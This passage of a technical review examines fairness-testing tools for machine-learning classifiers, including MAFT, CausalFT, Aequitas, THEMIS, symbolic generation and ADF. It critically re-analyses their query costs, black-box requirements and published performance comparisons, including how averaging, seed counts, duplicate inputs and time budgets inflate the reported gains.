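The published MAFT procedure does not limit x + h to valid values, so it produces an invalid input when an attribute is at the top of its range. For the highest occupation code, MAFT queries the model with an occupation that does not exist. The network will return a meaningless number, and an online service might reject the query.

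### What the estimate costs in queries

With n attributes, estimating one gradient takes n + 1 model runs, one for the original input and one for each changed attribute. MAFT needs gradients for both members of a pair, so it takes 2(n + 1) runs. Wang and colleagues put all the changed inputs into one batch, which a network can process in about the same time as a single input. They report that MAFT is only slightly slower than EIDIG as a result.

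Batching saves time but not queries. In the local phase, MAFT follows EIDIG's schedule of at most 200 pairs of gradients for the 1,000 steps around each seed. The totals for gender, which needs two runs per flip check, are:

| Data | Attributes | Runs per pair of gradients | Gradient runs per seed, at most | Flip-check runs per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 12 | 26 | 5,200 | 2,000 |
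| MEPS15 (US medical spending) | 137 | 276 | 55,200 | 2,000 |

With 1,000 seeds, the gradients alone could take 5.2 million queries on Census Income and 55.2 million on MEPS15. A tester who can run the model locally could make that many queries, but an auditor who sends applications to a bank one at a time could not. On a model with many attributes, the auditor would use nearly all of the query budget on gradients.

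### Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing: choosing which attributes to hold still

Du and Chen observe that protected attributes interact with some attributes much more than with others. In a neural network trained on Census Income, the effect of age depended heavily on marital status but little on education. Generators that treat all non-protected attributes alike don't account for this. Du and Chen's framework, CausalFT, works on top of an existing generator, and they test it with six, including ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG and ExpGA.

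CausalFT first fits a causal graph to the training data with LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear effects and uses the shape of the noise to infer which attributes influence others. It then finds the attributes that the protected one affects directly on a path to the outcome. For each of these, it computes a causal effect from 100 sampled rows, repeats this 20 times and takes the median. It selects the attribute with the largest effect, which Du and Chen call the most causally relevant one. On a law school dataset with race as the protected attribute, it selected the admission test score, which had an effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

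During the search, the generator treats the selected attribute as if it were protected too. This has two consequences:

- The members of a pair can differ in both attributes, for example in age and in weekly hours.
- The generator holds both attributes fixed while it changes the others.

Some of the pairs found this way are not discriminatory under the usual definition, because the difference in hours may have caused the change of label. CausalFT repairs these pairs at the end. For each member of a pair, it searches the test data for a row that differs only in the protected attribute and gets a different label. If it finds none, it drops that member.

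Suppose savings is the selected attribute in the toy model, and the generator finds that (2, 6) in group 0 is rejected and (2, 9) in group 1 is approved. If the test data contain (2, 6) in group 1, which the model approves, that row forms a valid pair with the first input. No row can form a valid pair with the second input, because (2, 9) has a sum of 11 and the model approves it for both groups.

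The repair depends on finding an exact match. The sizes of the datasets suggest that failures are likely, though Du and Chen consider them unlikely because the generators produce so many samples. Their version of Census Income has 4.81 billion possible inputs and about 13,600 test rows. If age takes 74 values, there are 65 million combinations of the other attributes, so an input drawn uniformly from the domain has at most about a 1 in 4,800 chance of matching a test row on those attributes. Generators start from real rows, which improves the odds, but each further change makes a match less likely.

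The causal graph is also doubtful. On Census Income, Du and Chen report that age affects gender through marital status, which would mean that marital status influences a person's gender. They argue that the graph is reliable because it changes little when they resample the data. Graphs from LiNGAM differed by 1.6 edges on average, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for two other methods. But a method with the wrong assumptions can make the same mistake on every sample, so this stability doesn't show that the graph is correct.

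The effect formula takes the difference between the probability of the outcome after setting the protected attribute and the probability after setting the other attribute, then multiplies it by the strength of the link between the two attributes. This does not measure interaction directly, so an attribute with a strong effect of its own can score highly even if it does not change the effect of age.

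These objections concern the explanation of why CausalFT works more than its results, since a wrong causal graph may still identify an attribute worth holding fixed. Du and Chen report that CausalFT improved the generator in 93% of 1,296 cases and did better than a ranking by plain correlation in 64%.

### What "black-box" requires in practice

Black-box tools differ in which outputs they use and in what else the tester must supply.

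| Tool | Model output | What else the tester needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG | Labels, in principle | Training data | Both phases, merged into one queue |
| AFT | Labels, in principle | Inputs for fitting the trees | Both phases, replaced by sampling paths |
| ExpGA | Probabilities | Training data | Seeds, and the search that follows |
| I&D | Labels | Training data with outcomes; the model's structure and training settings | Seeds only |
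| MAFT | Probabilities | Training data | The gradient calculation in both phases |
| CausalFT | Same as its generator | Training and test data with outcomes | The pairs to look for and the attributes to change, in both phases |

SG and AFT can work with labels alone because their decision trees can learn from them. But SG also uses LIME, whose standard software for tables requires probabilities, so a tester with only labels would have to adapt SG.

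Many real systems return only a decision. For this case Wang and colleagues suggest giving the predicted label a probability of 1 and the other label 0, which they call coarse. On the toy model this disables MAFT's global phase, which cannot move from any input outside the band. At (2, 2), raising income or savings by one changes neither group's label, so every estimate is zero and the search does not move. At (4, 3), the same step changes the label for group 1 but not for group 0, so the two signs differ and the same-sign rule leaves both attributes unchanged.

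ExpGA has a similar problem. When the model returns only labels, ExpGA's fitness is 1 for discriminatory instances and 0 for everything else, so it can breed only from discriminatory instances it has already found. If the first population contains none, every selection probability is 0/0, which is undefined.

Training data are just as hard for an outsider to get. A bank is unlikely to share its past loan files with an auditor, and I&D also requires the auditor to train a copy of the bank's model. THEMIS and Aequitas need only the list of attributes and their possible values, and both work with labels. They have less guidance than the later tools, but they are the ones an outside auditor could run without the model owner's help.

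## Comparisons among THEMIS, Aequitas, symbolic generation and ADF

Between 2018 and 2021, the Aequitas, SG and ADF papers each compared their tool with earlier ones and reported a large improvement. Their headline figures are hard to compare because the evaluations used different kinds of model, different budgets and different ways of averaging results.

### Aequitas against random inputs

Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on about 32,000 rows of census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and tested them only for gender discrimination. They used a random input generator as the baseline in place of THEMIS. The table gives the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory.

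| Classifier | Random inputs | Aequitas, fully directed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% | 20.4 |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% | 13.7 |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% | 8.4 |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% | 6.8 |
| Ensemble of a random forest and a decision tree | 8.23% | 37.90% | 4.6 |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% | 4.2 |

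The reported average improvement of 9.6 times is the mean of the six ratios. Random inputs estimate a model's density, so each ratio is a success rate divided by a density. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the ratio can be at most about 12 on the random forest and about 290 on the neural network. The average therefore combines models with very different limits on the possible improvement.

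Much of Aequitas's gain over random inputs came from searching near a seed. The version that never updates its probabilities did 5.0 times as well as random inputs on average, and the fully directed version roughly doubled that version's rate of discriminatory inputs. The learned probabilities helped least on the neural network, where they raised the rate from 2.15% to 2.90%.

Udeshi and colleagues also timed how long each method took to collect 10,000 discriminatory inputs. The fully directed version of Aequitas needed 83% less time on average than random generation. On the neural network it took 208 seconds against 6,157, making it 30 times as fast. Its success rate there was only 8.4 times as high, so each Aequitas input must have taken less than a third of the time of a random one, even though Aequitas does more work per input. On the fair support vector machine, its success rate was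 20 times as high but it was only 7 times as fast. Udeshi and colleagues don't explain these mismatches, so the timings are weaker evidence than the success rates.

### SG against THEMIS

Agarwal and colleagues compared symbolic generation (SG) with THEMIS. They used eight datasets from six sources, since two were modified versions of Census Income and German Credit from the THEMIS experiments. They trained a logistic regression model on each dataset, and each tool generated up to 1,000 distinct inputs per task.

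| Dataset and protected attribute | THEMIS: discriminatory / generated | SG: discriminatory / generated |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 166 / 999 | 598 / 1,000 |
| German Credit, age | 90 / 999 | 359 / 1,000 |
| German Credit (modified), gender | 44 / 598 | 420 / 1,000 |
| Census Income, race | 70 / 999 | 175 / 1,000 |
| Census Income, sex | 1 / 990 | 462 / 1,000 |
| Census Income (modified), race | 57 / 999 | 609 / 1,000 |
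| Census Income (modified), sex | 7 / 999 | 176 / 1,000 |
| Car rentals, gender | 198 / 680 | 801 / 1,000 |
| Fraud detection, age | 3 / 999 | 0 / 656 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0 / 999 | 1 / 1,000 |
| US executions, race | 2 / 999 | 6 / 1,000 |
| US executions, sex | 8 / 999 | 31 / 1,000 |

Symbolic generation (SG) did better than THEMIS in every task except fraud detection. Agarwal and colleagues report that SG produced 3.72 times more successful tests. This figure compares the tools' average success rates over the 12 tasks, 30.3% for SG and 6.4% for THEMIS. SG's average is about 4.7 times THEMIS's, or 3.7 times more.

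Averaging the ratios, as Udeshi and colleagues did, would have given a very different overall figure. Bank Marketing has no ratio, because THEMIS found no instances there. The other 11 ratios have a mean of 47 and a median of 3.9. The mean is so high mostly because THEMIS found only one instance for sex on Census Income.

Some of SG's searches also covered little of the input domain, which its totals don't show. On the modified census data with race protected, SG used one training row as a seed, and its directed search produced the other 999 inputs. On German Credit with gender protected, it used two seed rows. The undirected search supplied only 150 of the experiment's 11,656 inputs, and all 150 were on the US executions data. THEMIS found fewer discriminatory instances, but it drew its inputs from across the domain.

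Agarwal and colleagues tested SG with parts of it turned off. With both kinds of symbolic search off, 25% of training rows in four tasks were discriminatory, compared with 12% of random inputs. The starting point mattered much less with the full search on. SG then found 1,756 instances in those tasks starting from training rows and 1,673 starting from random inputs. Most of its advantage over THEMIS therefore came from searching around instances it had already found, as with Aequitas.

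Logistic regression is a favourable case for this kind of search. Changing gender shifts the weighted sum by a fixed amount, so all the discriminatory inputs lie in one band between two parallel boundaries, as in the toy model. Once a search finds the band, it can keep moving along it. A neural network's discriminatory inputs can lie in many separate regions, so a result on logistic regression is weak evidence about how the tools compare on neural networks.

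### ADF against Aequitas

Zhang and colleagues tested fully connected six-layer networks on the three usual datasets. They ran the fully directed version of Aequitas from its public repository. As described earlier, the scikit-learn script in that repository rewards changes that fail, so the baseline may have differed from the published algorithm.

Each tool received 1,000 starting inputs, or 600 on German Credit, and took 1,000 local steps around every seed it found. The counts in the table exclude duplicate inputs.

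| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas: generated | Aequitas: discriminatory | ADF: generated | ADF: discriminatory | Ratio of discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 56,955 | 6,045 | 491,650 | 256,980 | 42.5 |
| Census Income, race | 54,734 | 4,737 | 344,162 | 139,179 | 29.4 |
| Census Income, gender | 32,148 | 2,930 | 259,227 | 47,644 | 16.3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 32,870 | 8,949 | 700,285 | 364,758 | 40.8 |
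| German Credit, age | 99,560 | 38,479 | 398,209 | 233,664 | 6.1 |
| German Credit, gender | 33,137 | 4,996 | 312,919 | 73,497 | 14.7 |

ADF generates on average 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas. This is the mean of the six ratios in the last column, which range from 6 to 43. Across all six tasks, ADF found 1,115,722 instances and Aequitas 66,136, a ratio of about 17.

The two averages differ because the mean of ratios weights every task equally, while the ratio of totals gives more weight to tasks where Aequitas found many instances. German Credit with age protected supplied 58% of the instances Aequitas found, and without that task the ratio of totals rises from 17 to 32. The mean of ratios also depends on which tool's count is the numerator. Aequitas found on average 6.3% as many instances as ADF, which inverts to a factor of 16. The geometric mean is 20 and gives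 the same factor either way.

ADF did far better than the other tools on most of these tasks by any of these averages. But the budget allowed the tools to generate different numbers of inputs, since a tool that finds more seeds also gets more local steps. On Bank Marketing, ADF generated 21 times as many distinct inputs as Aequitas.

### Each phase on its own

Zhang and colleagues also tested the global and local phases separately, with SG included. In the global test, each tool again had 1,000 starting inputs (600 on German Credit), and the figures are the numbers of seeds found. In the local test, all three tools searched around the same seeds with 1,000 steps each. The paper gives no unit for the local figures, but they are consistent with an average number of discriminatory inputs per seed.

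| Dataset and protected attribute | Global: Aequitas | Global: SG | Global: ADF | Local: Aequitas | Local: SG | Local: ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 101 | 291 | 658 | 216 | 422 | 598 |
| Census Income, race | 95 | 139 | 456 | 153 | 371 | 526 |
| Census Income, gender | 37 | 54 | 334 | 189 | 210 | 321 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 43 | 142 | 872 | 221 | 634 | 708 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 247 | 594 | 448 | 600 | 750 |
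| German Credit, gender | 47 | 87 | 451 | 142 | 280 | 337 |

On average, ADF found 8.9 times as many seeds as Aequitas and 4.2 times as many as SG. In the local phase, the ratios fell to 2.5 for Aequitas and 1.3 for SG.

### Where the 25-fold gap comes from

The number of discriminatory instances is the product of three quantities: the number of seeds, the distinct inputs generated per seed, and the success rate. On Census Income with age protected, this gives

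- ADF: 658 seeds × 747 inputs × 52.3% ≈ 257,000
- Aequitas: 101 seeds × 564 inputs × 10.6% ≈ 6,000

This assumes that the main run had the same seed counts as the global test. The numbers are consistent with that, since the seeds could have produced the reported number of distinct inputs in all 12 runs. Dividing ADF's figures by those of Aequitas splits each gap between them into three factors.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Overall ratio | Seeds | Distinct inputs per seed | Success rate |
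|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 42.5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Census Income, race | 29.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Census Income, gender | 16.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 40.8 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| German Credit, age | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| German Credit, gender | 14.7 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The number of seeds is the largest factor in every task, and the easiest for Aequitas to change. Aequitas finds seeds by drawing random inputs, and on Census Income with age protected, about one draw in ten was a seed. At that rate, about 6,500 draws would have given it the 658 seeds that ADF had. The extra 5,500 draws would add less than 1% to the 658,000 local steps then run from those seeds.

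If the additional seeds had been as productive as the first ones, ADF would have found between 1.5 and 6.5 times as many instances as Aequitas, with an average of 3.3. That is close to the result of the local test. The true gap would probably be somewhat larger, because Zhang and colleagues show that Aequitas finds fewer and fewer new instances as it processes more seeds, while ADF's total grows steadily.

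### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues write that they left THEMIS out of their comparison because Agarwal and colleagues had shown it to be significantly less effective. That evidence came from logistic regression, and neither team had compared THEMIS with another method on a deep network.

The ADF paper nevertheless gives enough data to estimate what random sampling would have found. For their retraining experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured each network's density on a large random sample. The table compares this density with the two tools' success rates. The last two columns compare ADF's global phase, which runs up to ten flip checks from each starting input, with up to ten random draws.

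| Dataset and protected attribute | Density | Aequitas success rate | ADF success rate | Chance of a hit in ten random draws | Starting inputs from which ADF found an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 10.9% | 10.6% | 52.3% | 68% | 66% |
| Census Income, race | 9.8% | 8.7% | 40.4% | 64% | 46% |
| Census Income, gender | 3.1% | 9.1% | 18.4% | 27% | 33% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.6% | 27.2% | 52.1% | 38% | 87% |
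| German Credit, age | 27.9% | 38.6% | 58.7% | 96% | 99% |
| German Credit, gender | 7.7% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 55% | 75% |

On Census Income with age or race protected, Aequitas did no better than random sampling would have. Over the six tasks, its success rate averaged 2.3 times the density of discriminatory inputs, far below the 9.6 times that Udeshi and colleagues reported on mostly simpler models. ADF beat random sampling on every task, by a factor of 2 to 11 per distinct input.

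In the global phase, the gradient's advantage depends on the task. It is large on Bank Marketing, but on Census Income with race as the protected attribute, ten random draws would have found a discriminatory instance more often than ten gradient steps.

Random sampling is also fast. Udeshi and colleagues' timings imply that their random generator tested about 470 inputs a second on their neural network. At that speed, it would find 1,000 discriminatory instances for gender on Zhang and colleagues' Census network in 68 seconds, while ADF took 79. This estimate is very rough, because the machines and networks differ and Zhang and colleagues' six-layer network probably runs more slowly. Still, it suggests that THEMIS, or any random sampler, would have been competitive with ADF where discriminatory instances are common.

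Comparing the tools by number of instances also overlooks the purpose of THEMIS, which is to measure the density of discriminatory inputs. For race on Census Income, THEMIS found 70 discriminatory inputs among 999, which puts the density at 7%, plus or minus about 1.6 points at 95% confidence. SG's 175 out of 1,000 does not provide such an estimate.

### ADF against SG

SG mixes its global and local searches in one queue, so Zhang and colleagues could not give it a fixed number of steps per seed. Instead, they ran ADF and SG for 500 seconds each. Agarwal and colleagues had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues reimplemented SG from the published description.

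| Dataset and protected attribute | SG: discriminatory | ADF: discriminatory | SG success rate | ADF success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 544 | 3,453 | 42.2% | 42.1% |
| Census Income, race | 632 | 4,290 | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Census Income, gender | 280 | 4,164 | 18.9% | 18.1% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 842 | 3,587 | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| German Credit, age | 1,574 | 3,923 | 57.2% | 68.0% |
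| German Credit, gender | 926 | 4,091 | 28.9% | 27.8% |

ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances as symbolic generation (SG) on average. Zhang and colleagues report that ADF also had a higher average success rate, 42.8% to 41.5%, and suggest that SG's decision trees explain deep networks poorly. But ADF's lead in success rate comes entirely from German Credit with age protected, and SG had a slightly higher rate in the other five tasks.

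ADF's advantage in this test is therefore speed. Over the six tasks it generated about 23 distinct inputs a second, against about 4 for SG. The ADF team reconstructed SG themselves, so the size of the gap partly reflects how efficiently they wrote it. But a solver and an explainer will always take more computation than a gradient, so it is believable that ADF is faster.

### Time to find 1,000 instances

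The third test measured the seconds each tool needed to produce 1,000 discriminatory instances.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Aequitas | SG | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 173 | 720 | 59 |
| Census Income, race | 129 | 506 | 66 |
| Census Income, gender | 158 | 2,128 | 79 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 191 | 522 | 107 |
| German Credit, age | 176 | 322 | 65 |
| German Credit, gender | 156 | 477 | 103 |

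On average, ADF took 49% as long as Aequitas and 15% as long as SG. It was therefore about twice as productive per second as Aequitas, far less than 25 times as productive.

According to the abstract of the 2021 article, the 25-fold gain came from runs "within a same reasonable time", but that comparison limited the number of starting inputs rather than the time. At the speeds in the table, the 6,045 instances that Aequitas found for age on Census Income would take about 17 minutes, and ADF's 256,980 would take more than four hours. If Aequitas had kept up its pace for that long, it would have found about 88,000 instances, and ADF would have found 2.9 times as many instead of 42.5 times as many. The 88,000 is an optimistic estimate because Aequitas has declining returns.

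In the abstract of the 2020 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that ADF generates 25 times as many discriminatory instances "using much less time (half to 1/7)". The two figures come from separate tests, and the time saving is already for an equal number of instances, so it would be wrong to multiply them and conclude that ADF is 50 times as fast as Aequitas.

The timings in the journal version are also inconsistent. At the rates in the table, ADF should have found between about 4,700 and 8,500 instances in 500 seconds, which is 1.2 to 2.4 times what it found in the 500-second test. SG's results are more consistent. The tools rank in the same order in both tests, but a speed ratio for ADF calculated from either test could be off by a factor of two.

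### Text classifiers

None of the earlier tools works on text, so for the text experiments Zhang and colleagues built their own baseline, which replaces random words with synonyms. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read text word by word, to recognise toxic comments in two datasets. With four protected attributes (country, ethnicity, race and religion), this made 16 tasks.

ADF turned 4.4 times as many ordinary comments into discriminatory ones in the global phase as random replacement did, and ended the local phase with 2.7 times as many discriminatory instances. Its local success rate was 91.7%, against 82.7% for random replacement. Random replacement's rate is high because changing one word to a synonym in a comment of about 80 words rarely changes the label.

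Here too, most of the gap comes from the number of seeds. In the first task, country in Wikipedia comments, 31 comments were discriminatory before any change. Random replacement found 29 more and ADF found 131 more, so the local phase began with 60 seeds for random replacement and 162 for ADF. The extra seeds account for a factor of 2.7 in the total gap of 3.1, and ADF's higher success rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.14.

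Random replacement reached 5,000 instances sooner than ADF in 10 of the 16 text tasks, because computing gradients through a recurrent network takes longer than swapping words.

### Repeated inputs

Local search often retests inputs, as in the four steps on the toy model, so a tool that counts every visit can report far more discriminatory instances than the number of distinct ones it found.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the THEMIS code included duplicate inputs in its results, and they changed it to remove them before their comparison. Duplicates do little harm to a density estimate, because each random draw is an independent sample even if it repeats an earlier one, but they matter when a tester counts instances.

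The results of Udeshi and colleagues contain a larger puzzle. They put the size of the input domain at one million, so the number of discriminatory inputs that exist is one million times each classifier's estimated density of such inputs. The number Aequitas found is its success rate times the number of inputs it generated.

| Classifier | Discriminatory inputs in a domain of a million | Discriminatory inputs Aequitas generated |
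|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 38,600 | 251,300 |
| Ensemble | 77,300 | 206,700 |
| Random forest | 88,400 | 99,000 |
| Decision tree | 4,800 | 16,500 |
| Neural network | 3,900 | 4,100 |
| Standard support vector machine | 3,300 | 1,200 |

On five of the six classifiers, Aequitas generated more discriminatory inputs than a domain of a million inputs would contain, so either the counts include repeats or the domain is larger. For the fair support vector machine, the domain would need at least 6.5 million inputs for all the instances to be distinct, which is quite possible given how many combinations the census attributes allow. The same problem affects the timing test, because a domain of a million would contain fewer than 10,000 different discriminatory inputs for three of the classifiers.

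Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that duplicate inputs also play a part. If their seed counts describe the main run, 15% to 44% of the inputs Aequitas generated were duplicates, compared with 20% to 33% for ADF. They attribute the duplicates in Aequitas to its shared probabilities, which Zheng and colleagues also blame for a lack of diversity in its instances.

Udeshi and colleagues do not state whether their success rates include repeated inputs. If the rates do, the 9.6-fold improvement is overstated, because random draws from a large domain almost never repeat an input and a local search often does. Zhang and colleagues count only distinct inputs, so their rates do not have this problem.

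## Comparisons since 2021 and what changes the ranking

Since 2021, developers of new tools have usually reported finding more discriminatory instances than ADF, but by much smaller margins than the 25-fold gap between ADF and Aequitas. The CausalFT experiments compared six tools on Census Income, using 10,000 distinct inputs from each. With gender or race protected, the best tool found between 1.1 and 1.7 times as many instances as the worst. Larger gaps mostly appear when the tools have different numbers of seeds or run for different lengths of time.

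### Budgets, models and main results

A comparison can limit the number of seeds and steps, the number of distinct inputs, or the running time, and the choice of limit affects which tool looks best. The last column shows which results come from setups similar enough to compare across studies.

| Source | Tools | Models and data | Limit for each tool, and repeats | Main result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
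| Zhang, Zhang and Zhang | EIDIG, ADF | Six-layer networks | 1,000 seeds × 1,000 steps | EIDIG found 19% more instances, with a speedup of 121% | Wang and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues | MAFT, EIDIG, ADF, Aequitas | Six-layer networks, 7 datasets, 14 tasks | 1,000 seeds × 1,000 steps; 3 runs, t-tests | MAFT, EIDIG and ADF found similar numbers | Zhang, Zhang and Zhang |
| *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* | Aequitas, SG, ADF and EIDIG, with and without I&D seeds | Six-layer networks, 3 datasets, 7 tasks | 100 seeds × 100 steps; 10 runs, no significance test | Average count rose from 1,803 to 3,038 with I&D | None |
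| Quan and colleagues | ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair | Neural networks | 100,000 local steps | ADF found the most | None |
| Monjezi and colleagues | DICE, Aequitas, ADF, NeuronFair | Six-layer networks, 10 datasets | 15 minutes; 10 runs | DICE found 2.3 to 27 times as many as the others | None |
| Du and Chen | ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG, ExpGA and BREAM, with and without CausalFT | Two networks, logistic regression, random forest; 8 datasets, 18 tasks | 10,000 distinct inputs; 10 runs, U-test and effect size | CausalFT improved 1,209 of 1,296 results | None |
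| Zhao and colleagues | AFT, ExpGA, SG, THEMIS | Tree ensembles | One hour | AFT found the most on five of seven tasks | None |

Wang and colleagues copied EIDIG's settings, so the first two rows share the same setup. But only the ratios between tools are comparable across those rows, because each team trained its own networks and every tool finds more discriminatory inputs in a more discriminatory network.

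Most of these tests also lack a random baseline. Wang and colleagues left out THEMIS, citing the same logistic-regression evidence as Zhang and colleagues. The DICE and CausalFT experiments have no random sampler either, so they compare guided searches only with each other and don't measure how much the guidance helps.

### EIDIG, ADF and MAFT find similar numbers

On average, MAFT found 8% more discriminatory instances than ADF and 6% more than EIDIG, but t-tests showed no significant difference in count among the three. With only three runs per task, the tests could have missed a real difference of a few percent.

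MAFT was 71% faster than ADF and 16% slower than EIDIG, though the difference from EIDIG was not significant. These averages imply that EIDIG was about twice as fast as ADF and found about 2% more instances, but the estimates are rough because averages of ratios do not combine exactly. The speed gain is close to the one Zhang, Zhang and Zhang first reported, but the gain in count is much smaller than their 19%. The test is not fully independent of EIDIG, since Wang and colleagues thank its first author for help in refining the experiments.

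In their abstract, Wang and colleagues say that MAFT beats existing black-box methods by about 14.69 times in effectiveness and 32.58 times in efficiency. The effectiveness figure compares MAFT with Aequitas in the main test. The efficiency figure compares its speed with that of SG in a test limited to 100 seeds and 100 steps because SG was too slow for the main one. MAFT was 28% slower than Aequitas.

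### Better seeds help Aequitas most

I&D replaces a tool's starting inputs with known discriminatory instances and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. The table gives the average number of instances each tool found over seven tasks on Census Income, COMPAS and Bank Marketing.

| Tool | Own starting inputs | I&D seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 | 26.2 |
| SG | 371 | 415 | 1.1 |
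| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 | 1.2 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 | 1.4 |

With its own starting inputs, ADF found 29 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, but only 1.3 times as many with I&D seeds. The I&D seeds also moved Aequitas from last place to third, ahead of SG, and put EIDIG narrowly ahead of ADF.

The limits on the search explain most of this. Each tool had 100 starting inputs and took up to 100 local steps around each discriminatory one. About 4% of random inputs were discriminatory, so Aequitas would typically have had about four seeds and up to 400 local steps. With I&D, it had 100 seeds and up to 10,000 local steps. On COMPAS with gender protected, the number of discriminatory inputs it found rose from 5 to 2,050.

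The average improvement of 1.68 times is a poor guide to the improvement for any one tool, because Aequitas accounted for 63% of the total gain and SG for 1%. An ADF user can expect about 17% more instances.

Whether EIDIG beats ADF also depends on the dataset. With the tools' own starting inputs, EIDIG found more discriminatory inputs on all three Census Income tasks, for example 1,180 against 781 for gender. ADF found more on Bank Marketing and on all three COMPAS tasks, for example 6,840 against 3,324 for age.

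### Six tools with the same number of inputs

To test CausalFT, Du and Chen first ran the six existing generators without it. They developed none of the six, so the comparison is fairly independent. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 distinct inputs that were discriminatory for gender on Census Income.

| Model | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | SG | ExpGA | BREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 27.2 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 22.6 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
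| Six-layer network | 29.1 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 24.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Logistic regression | 17.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Random forest | 15.5 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 17.3 |

NeuronFair comes first and SG last on all four models, but the order in between changes. BREAM, another black-box generator, is fifth on the five-layer network and second on the random forest. ExpGA overtakes ADF on logistic regression. The best and worst tools differ by about four percentage points on the two simpler models and by ten or eleven on the networks.

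Logistic regression and random forests have no hidden neurons, so Du and Chen had to modify the three white-box tools, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair, to use the model's coefficients or its measure of attribute importance instead. The rows for these models therefore show results for the adapted versions.

A limit on distinct inputs removes speed from the comparison, which helps SG most, because slowness is its main handicap against ADF.

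Success rates from different papers are as hard to compare as counts. Fan and colleagues reported an average of about 49% for ExpGA on tabular data, far above the 15% to 27% it achieved here.

NeuronFair's lead over ADF also depends on how the search is limited. In the 15-minute DICE test on Census Income with sex protected, NeuronFair found about 19% more instances than ADF. But across all the DICE tasks, ADF had the higher success rate in the local phase, at 33.0% against 29.6%. When Quan and colleagues gave both tools the same number of seeds and local steps, ADF found about 30% more instances than NeuronFair.

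### What CausalFT adds to a generator

CausalFT's 93% improvement rate is based on 1,296 results, each for one combination of task, model, generator and one of three measures. Only 432 of the results use the flip check, which determines the share of discriminatory inputs. The other two measures assess group fairness on the generated inputs, and Du and Chen treat a larger gap between groups as a better test. One of these, equal opportunity difference, depends on each person's correct outcome, which generated inputs do not have.

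The gains in discriminatory inputs are modest. Du and Chen highlight NeuronFair on a Dutch census dataset with gender as the protected attribute, where CausalFT raised the number of instances from 3,020 to 3,440. On Census Income with the same protected attribute and the five-layer network, the average over the six generators rose from 27.5% to 28.5%, but EIDIG fell from 30.8% to 30.1% and ExpGA fell from 26.7% to 24.9%.

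The statistical tests deserve some caution because the results vary surprisingly little between runs. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the share is usually 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so even very small differences can be statistically significant. Checking 10,000 independent inputs with a success rate of 27% would give a standard deviation of 0.44 points by chance alone, and the procedure also calls for a new data split and a newly trained model in each run, which should add more variation.

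Du and Chen also tested a simpler method that uses correlation instead of causal analysis to choose which attribute to hold fixed. CausalFT did significantly better in 831 cases, the two were similar in 432, and correlation did better in 33. Both methods chose the same attribute on 6 of the 18 tasks. Du and Chen report that CausalFT adds at most about 270 seconds of running time.

### Changing how the tested network was built

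Most papers test each tool on a carefully trained network. Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, asked whether the results hold when the network's developers have been less careful. They reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 kept all the conditions they examined fixed. They then varied three of these conditions, one at a time:

- **Hyperparameters**, the settings that a developer chooses before training. They varied nine of these, including the number of layers (2 to 10), the number of neurons per layer (16 to 1,024) and the learning rate.
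- **Selection bias**, meaning a skewed mix of protected groups in the training data. For example, white people might make up 15% of the rows with a favourable outcome.
- **Label bias**, meaning a skewed share of favourable outcomes among the training rows for the protected groups.

The baseline was an ideal network, with tuned hyperparameters and both biases removed. For each condition, Du and Chen sampled ten settings and ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets, with a budget of 1,000 inputs per run and 30 repeats. They count 10,800 cases because they measured ten outcomes for each combination of dataset, tool and setting.

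The table shows in how many of the 36 pairs of dataset and tool the share of discriminatory inputs was better than on the ideal network.

| Condition | Pairs better than on the ideal network |
|---|---|
| Untuned hyperparameters | 15 (42%) |
| Selection bias | 22 (61%) |
| Label bias | 23 (64%) |

The tools tended to do better on networks trained on biased data. Du and Chen attribute this to smoother search spaces, which guide the tools better. Biased data can also make a network more discriminatory, which may have given every tool more to find. Untuned hyperparameters could have left the tools less to find, because the learning rate went as low as one in a million and a network that has barely learned may give nearly everyone the same answer.

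Results also differed significantly among the ten settings within each condition. A tool's score on one network is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even when both networks use the same dataset.

The ranking of the tools changed much less than Du and Chen's abstract suggests. Their example of a changed ranking comes from the Diabetes dataset, where Aequitas was best on the ideal network but fell behind ADF when the hyperparameters were untuned. That ranking is based on how thoroughly the tests exercise the network's neurons, not on the share of discriminatory inputs.

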